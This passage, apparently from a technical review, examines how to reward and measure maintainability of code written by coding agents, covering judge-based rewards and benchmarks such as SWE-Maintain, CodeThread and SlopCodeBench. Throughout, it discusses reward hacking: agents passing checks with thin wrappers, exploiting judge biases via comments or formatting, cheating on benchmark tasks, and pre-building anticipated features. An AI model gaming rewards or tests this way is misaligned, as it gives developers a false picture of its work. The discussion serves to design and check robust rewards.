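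Factual checks are less exposed to this problem, because polished comments should not change the answer to whether four imports are gone. But an agent can pass a check without improving the code, for instance by creating the required function as a thin wrapper around code that is as tangled as before. Whoever writes the checklist has to anticipate this and add another item to rule it out.

One way to look for such biases before training is to have the judge score pairs of programs that differ only in comments, variable names or formatting. Some of these edits do help a reader, so the pairs should be ones where people see no improvement. The difference in score would then show how much a model could gain from edits that don't improve the code. Repeating the check during training would be even more useful, because the model's own attempts would contain whatever tricks it had found.

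### Judges as training rewards

Alibaba's Qwen team makes a more general version of this argument in *The Verification Horizon*, its June 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents. A good training signal should be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to exploitation by the model. The team considers model judges strong on scale and faithfulness but weak on robustness. It expects any fixed reward to lose its value as the model improves, and recommends updating the judge along with the model.

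Following that advice complicates measurement, because scores from different judges aren't comparable. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend using the same version of the judge when comparing models. A developer could follow both recommendations by updating the judge used in training and keeping a separate, unchanged one for evaluation. The two judges might share biases, though, particularly if they come from the same model family.

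One of the Qwen team's judges, the "quality judge", rates training tasks rather than the code that agents write. It explores the repository and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Together with monitoring of the agents' behavior, it cut the share of benchmark tasks that the model solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is strong evidence that a judge can improve a reward based on tests, but neither figure measures how well the solutions are designed.

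For web interfaces, the team does use rubrics to reward the output itself, covering function, appearance, layout and ease of use. Judges that only read the source code could be gamed through length, so the team had an agent open the finished page in a browser and try it out, which made the reward harder to exploit this way.

Refactoring has no direct equivalent of that browser test, because a well-refactored program behaves exactly like the original. The nearest equivalent would be to have someone change the code again.

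Xiaomi's and Cursor's rewards come closer to judging maintainability, but most of the published evidence that they make code easier to maintain comes from Xiaomi's own audits. None of the results described here from Xiaomi, Cursor or the Qwen team uses a held-out measure of maintainability.

The better rubrics are also hard to use in training because they take so much work to write and apply. At 40 hours per task, writing FrontierCode-style criteria for 10,000 environments, about the number that *GLM-5* describes, would take maintainers 400,000 hours. For grading, with 17 checks and 16 attempts per task, a judge that handles one check at a time would need 272 calls per task in each training step. Models could write the rubrics to save maintainers' time, but their biases would then affect both the criteria and the grades.

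Raghavendra and colleagues ask developers to use their benchmark only for evaluation, because a model trained on it may overfit to the vocabulary of its rubrics. An agent could learn the good habit of deleting old helpers and unused imports whenever it refactors, without getting better at deciding where the new code belongs.

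## Measuring quality by how hard the next change is: SWE-Maintain and related experiments

FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` criterion is based on one specific change that might be made later. A more direct approach is to have an agent make a further change, then record whether the agent succeeds and how much work the change takes.

The ideal comparison uses two versions of a program that behave the same. The same agent is given the same change request for each version, so any difference in success or resources used comes from the code or from chance. This method doesn't need a complexity formula, a human commit or a rubric, but somebody has to choose the request and write tests for it.

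### Scoring a refactoring by the features that follow

up-to-speed's *Code Quality Benchmark*, an open-source project on GitHub, applies this idea to refactoring. An agent refactors a ready-made program, and several other agents then independently add the same feature to copies of the result. In the project's example, the program is a room-booking app and the new feature lets users reserve speakers and projectors too. Each attempt earns nothing if the feature has a bug. Otherwise, it earns more points the fewer lines had to change, and the points go to the agent that did the refactoring.

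In the shipping example, this would favor the lookup table if the request were to add a fourth type, because the table needs one edit instead of three. But a shorter change isn't always easier. Three one-line edits in distant files are easier to get wrong than a new ten-line function. The score also needs a baseline from the program before refactoring, because some features take few lines in any design.

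Claude Code agents test the finished features in a browser, following instructions written partly in plain language, so a good refactoring can lose points because a testing agent made a mistake. The project's description includes no results.

### SWE-Maintain: the same task from two starting points

SWE-Maintain, a benchmark from October 2026, makes a similar comparison on a larger scale, but between developers' code and agents' code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues built 100 episodes of three successive changes each from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most of the changes are bug fixes, new features or changes to existing behavior. The median change affects 17 lines in one file, not counting tests. The team excluded pure refactorings, which add no behavior for a new test to check.

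An agent attempts the second and third changes on top of either developers' earlier changes or its own. The task, model and hidden tests are the same in both settings, and each run is a fresh session, so only the code carries over. The team also replayed the developers' changes to confirm that the earlier tests kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If any of the other earlier tests fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is therefore responsible.

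Pan and colleagues ran five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across 1,996 pairs of later attempts, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. The difference grew to 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. On the first change, where both settings start from identical code, agents did only 1.8 points better in the own-code setting, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

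| Later attempts | Number | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

About two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test, and these account for roughly nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss. Agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, partly because in this setup they couldn't see the tests and nobody had told them that anything was broken. But the old failures also made the new task harder.

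One such case comes from unidiff, a library that reads patches. The agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. It split the string into lines, which dropped the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the main constructor accept strings too. The agent copied its faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code, but it used the developers' method and succeeded when it started from theirs.

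*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes a similar pattern in how agents fail over many rounds of requests. The strongest agents can usually build the new feature, but they break something that already worked.

### What remained when the earlier tests passed

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, along with some they couldn't evaluate. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). The team concludes that agent code that passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

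That conclusion is a little too strong. For the new task alone, the difference in those 619 pairs was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of almost four points is still possible. The tasks in this group were also easier, judging by the success rates from developers' code. An agent probably writes its most convoluted code on hard tasks, and many of those were excluded because the code failed its tests. An agent can also do little damage to a project's structure in a 17-line change.

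In the 325 pairs where both attempts succeeded and kept the earlier tests passing, agents used a median of about 3% more tokens when working on their own code, which is within the margin of error.

The team also looked for properties of the agent's earlier change that predicted the next result. Agents more often succeeded on their own code but failed on the developers' when the earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed, or when it had lower cognitive complexity than the developers' version. The second finding gives some support for using cognitive complexity as a proxy for quality. But only four of the 24 associations tested were clear, and chance alone would produce about one. None of the six properties predicted when the agent's code would hurt the next result, though there were only 36 such cases.

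In one of those cases, the agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, work in Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task exercised. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next one, but it crashed when the developers' later code used `xrange`. The developers wrote that code with their own definition in place, so the crash is partly an artifact of adding their code to the agent's version.

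### CodeThread: a gap that metrics don't explain

The CodeThread study by Patel, Hou and colleagues, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026), found a gap in maintainability between agents' and developers' code, even though the agents' code passed all the existing tests. The researchers took issues from four existing benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each issue, and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests and didn't already fix the issue. The same model then tried to fix the issue in both the agent's version and the developers'.

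The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average loss was 8.2 points when the follow-up task was a refactoring and 4.1 when it was a bug fix. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, each model had one run per version, and GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent's code.

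Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases where a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. Differences between the versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of lines didn't predict which version the model succeeded on. A reward based on those metrics therefore wouldn't have helped choose the better starting point.

Changes to input checks and error handling were a better predictor. For example, the developers' code might raise an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's code silently returns `None`. If the agent's version had such a change, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. A model judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such differences, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

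These are changes in behavior that the tests missed, so they are weak evidence about structure. They also make CodeThread easier to reconcile with SWE-Maintain, where passing tests seemed to remove the disadvantage. In CodeThread, the agent had rewritten the functions that the next task would change, so any hidden difference in behavior was more likely to matter. The possible loss of almost four points in SWE-Maintain is also close to CodeThread's average for bug fixes.

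Memorization could also have widened CodeThread's gap, because a model that remembers the published fix has an advantage on the developers' code, which that fix was written for. CodeThread's sources include SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using in February 2026 because it "is increasingly contaminated", according to a statement that Kadam quotes.

### SonarSource's clean and messy repositories

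*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, May 2026) varied the cleanliness of code while trying to keep its behavior the same. The experiment used a cleaner and a messier version of each of six Java and Python repositories. In three, an agent degraded clean code by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into their callers and adding dead code. In the other three, an agent cleaned up existing code. Both versions had to pass the project's tests.

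Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which sells the analyzer SonarQube, and they defined cleaner code as code with fewer SonarQube findings. They also chose the repositories and designed the tasks, so a bias in their choices could have affected the results.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 trials in all. Its solutions passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret those returns as a sign that the agent was unsure about an earlier edit.

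The token savings are uncertain because the runs varied widely. The highest input token count among ten identical runs was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Excluding six simple control tasks, agents used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least that favorable to the cleaner version would occur about 22% of the time.

The reduction came mainly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on cleaner code. On tasks in a single complex method or class, it used 1.8% more.

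Two tasks suggest why the effect varies. In Apache's BCEL library, the cleanup replaced two very long `switch` statements with short ones that call named helper methods. The agent could find the right helper by searching for its name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In Netflix's job manager Genie, the cleanup added helper methods around some complex logic but left the logic unchanged. There the agent used 8% more tokens, a difference small enough to be noise. Both cleanups reduced SonarQube findings, but only the BCEL cleanup clearly reduced the tokens needed for the next change. A follow-up task should be able to separate useful extractions from churn in this way.

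*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents also use fewer tokens on code with a higher CodeHealth score, CodeScene's quality measure, but that the association disappears after accounting for file size. Agents reviewed and fixed 465 pull requests, and before that adjustment each extra point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use, depending on the model. The researchers interpret this to mean that agents use more tokens on unhealthy code because its files are longer. If so, a refactoring that raises the score without shortening the files an agent has to read may not reduce token use. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, though the team registered its main analysis before collecting all the data.

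### SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over longer sequences. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In each problem, an agent builds a program from scratch, then extends it between two and seven times. For example, a code-search tool handles only Python files at first and later has to support JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. The tests run the program from the outside, so the agent can design the inside as it likes.

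To track structure, the team measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 20 and ten nine-line functions with complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 60, so erosion is 200/260, or 0.77. Mechanically splitting the large function into three parts with complexities of 8, 7 and 7 would reduce erosion to 0, so erosion is as easy to game as other complexity scores.

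Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python repositories. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7, the main function of one program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had replaced a standard argument parser with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as needless code and over-engineering.

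| Model | Average erosion, plain → guided | Stages fully solved, plain → guided | Cost per stage, plain → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The guidance gave the programs a much better starting structure but generally didn't slow their decline from stage to stage. GPT-5.4 was the exception, as its code improved between the first stage and the last.

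Less erosion didn't make later stages easier or cheaper in this experiment. The prompt may have distracted the agents from solving the task, which would hide a benefit. But erosion was also a poor predictor in the ordinary runs, where its correlation was −0.02 with the next stage's pass rate and 0.17 with the next stage's cost. The number of lines was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50, though these may partly reflect that later stages have both longer programs and harder requests.

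### Does structure matter to a capable agent?

One explanation for these results is that structure matters little to a capable agent. An agent can search a whole repository in seconds and update three copies of a calculation with little effort. In SWE-Maintain and the SonarSource experiment, structural differences had no clear effect on success, and SlopCodeBench's cleaner programs were no easier to extend.

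The experiments may also have been too short. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that internal quality keeps development sustainable "over years". SWE-Maintain covers three changes, and each SonarSource task covers one. In SWE-Maintain, the loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, although inherited test failures could explain that growth. The SonarSource tasks were also too easy to show much effect on success, because the agent already passed more than 90% of the tests on messy code.

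Other evidence suggests that structure does matter. In SWE-Bench ProMax and SmellBench, agents often missed some of the files a change required. Code that forces an agent to edit many places should therefore cause more failures, particularly in large projects. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study of 39 commercial codebases in which files with low CodeHealth took human developers considerably longer to work on and had more defects. That study is also connected to CodeScene, and it shows an association rather than an effect of refactoring.

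These experiments suggest that refactoring probably doesn't have a large effect on whether agents succeed at one or two small changes. They don't show whether small savings add up over hundreds of changes. A better test would be to refactor a large project, keep a copy of the original, and have agents make the same 50 changes to each.

### Turning later changes into a reward

A developer could train a refactoring agent on the result of such a comparison. The simplest version is

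reward = T × (s_new − s_old)

T is 1 if the refactored program passes its existing tests and 0 otherwise. The share of follow-up attempts that succeed is s_new on the refactored program and s_old on the original. An unchanged program gets a reward of zero on average, and a refactoring that passes the tests but makes later work harder gets a negative reward. A second term could reward lower token use, but only among successful attempts, because an agent that gives up early also uses few tokens.

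The main obstacle is cost. If each task has 16 refactoring attempts, and agents try three follow-up requests four times each on every attempt, one training task needs 192 follow-up runs. At $1.51 per run, GPT-5.5's average cost per stage in SlopCodeBench, each task would cost about $290, and a single pass through 10,000 tasks would cost $2.9 million. A cheaper model could do the follow-up work, but the reward would favor code that suits that model.

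All those runs would still give a noisy score. If about half of the follow-up attempts succeed, the difference in success rate between the two versions has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with 12 runs on each. Reducing that to 2.5 points, enough to detect a five-point improvement, takes 800 runs on each version. Token use is somewhat less noisy. If it varies by about 30% between identical runs, which roughly fits the SonarSource data, detecting a 7% saving takes about 150 runs per version.

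Training can average out some noise over many tasks. But GRPO's rescaling would magnify chance differences between 16 equally good refactorings.

The choice of follow-up requests determines what counts as good design, as the lookup table in the shipping example shows. A project's own later commits are a realistic source of requests, but the tests in those commits may fail if the refactoring renamed or moved functions. SlopCodeBench and the SonarSource experiment avoid this problem by testing programs only through their public interfaces.

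The agent also must not see the requests in advance, or it could build the new features during the refactoring. Even then, a model might have learned the project's real history from its training data and prepare for the change that actually came next. Using several varied requests, including some that never occurred in the project, would make this knowledge less useful. It would also discourage agents from adding unneeded flexibility, as long as the extra code makes other requests harder to implement.

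When a follow-up attempt fails, the cause may be the refactoring, a mistake by the follow-up agent, or a request that was too hard. Running the same request on the original program, as SWE-Maintain does with the developers' code, separates these causes on average but not for any single failure. The follow-up agent's model also has to stay fixed during training, because otherwise scores could rise as it got better at making changes, even if the refactorings stayed the same.

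SWE-Maintain's results suggest that such a reward would respond mostly to broken behavior. That would be useful, since follow-up tests would catch some mistakes that the original tests missed, but stronger tests could catch them with fewer resources. The reward would reflect design only through the small difference that remained among refactorings that broke nothing.

Follow-up tasks may be more practical as a way to check rewards that take less compute. A developer could run the tasks on a few hundred refactorings, see which analyzer scores or judge ratings predict easier changes, and use those as rewards in training. The developer would need to repeat the check as training changes the model's refactorings.

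Even an accurate reward of this kind would measure how easily agents can change the code, and people may need something different. In one SonarSource repository, the cleaner version had about 8,000 more lines of comments than the messier one, and the agent used 1.2% more input tokens on it. After the researchers cut redundant comments and evened out the rest, the agent used 18.0% fewer on the cleaner version. A model trained to save tokens could learn to delete comments indiscriminately, including explanations a new developer would need. It might also leave duplicated code in place if the follow-up agents always find every copy, although a person could easily miss one.

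None of these experiments had people make the follow-up changes. Patel and colleagues considered it, but recruiting enough developers would have been too difficult. In a smaller, feasible trial, developers who don't know the project could make the same few changes before and after a refactoring. If the refactoring made agents faster but not the developers, the reward would be training the model to write code for agents rather than people.
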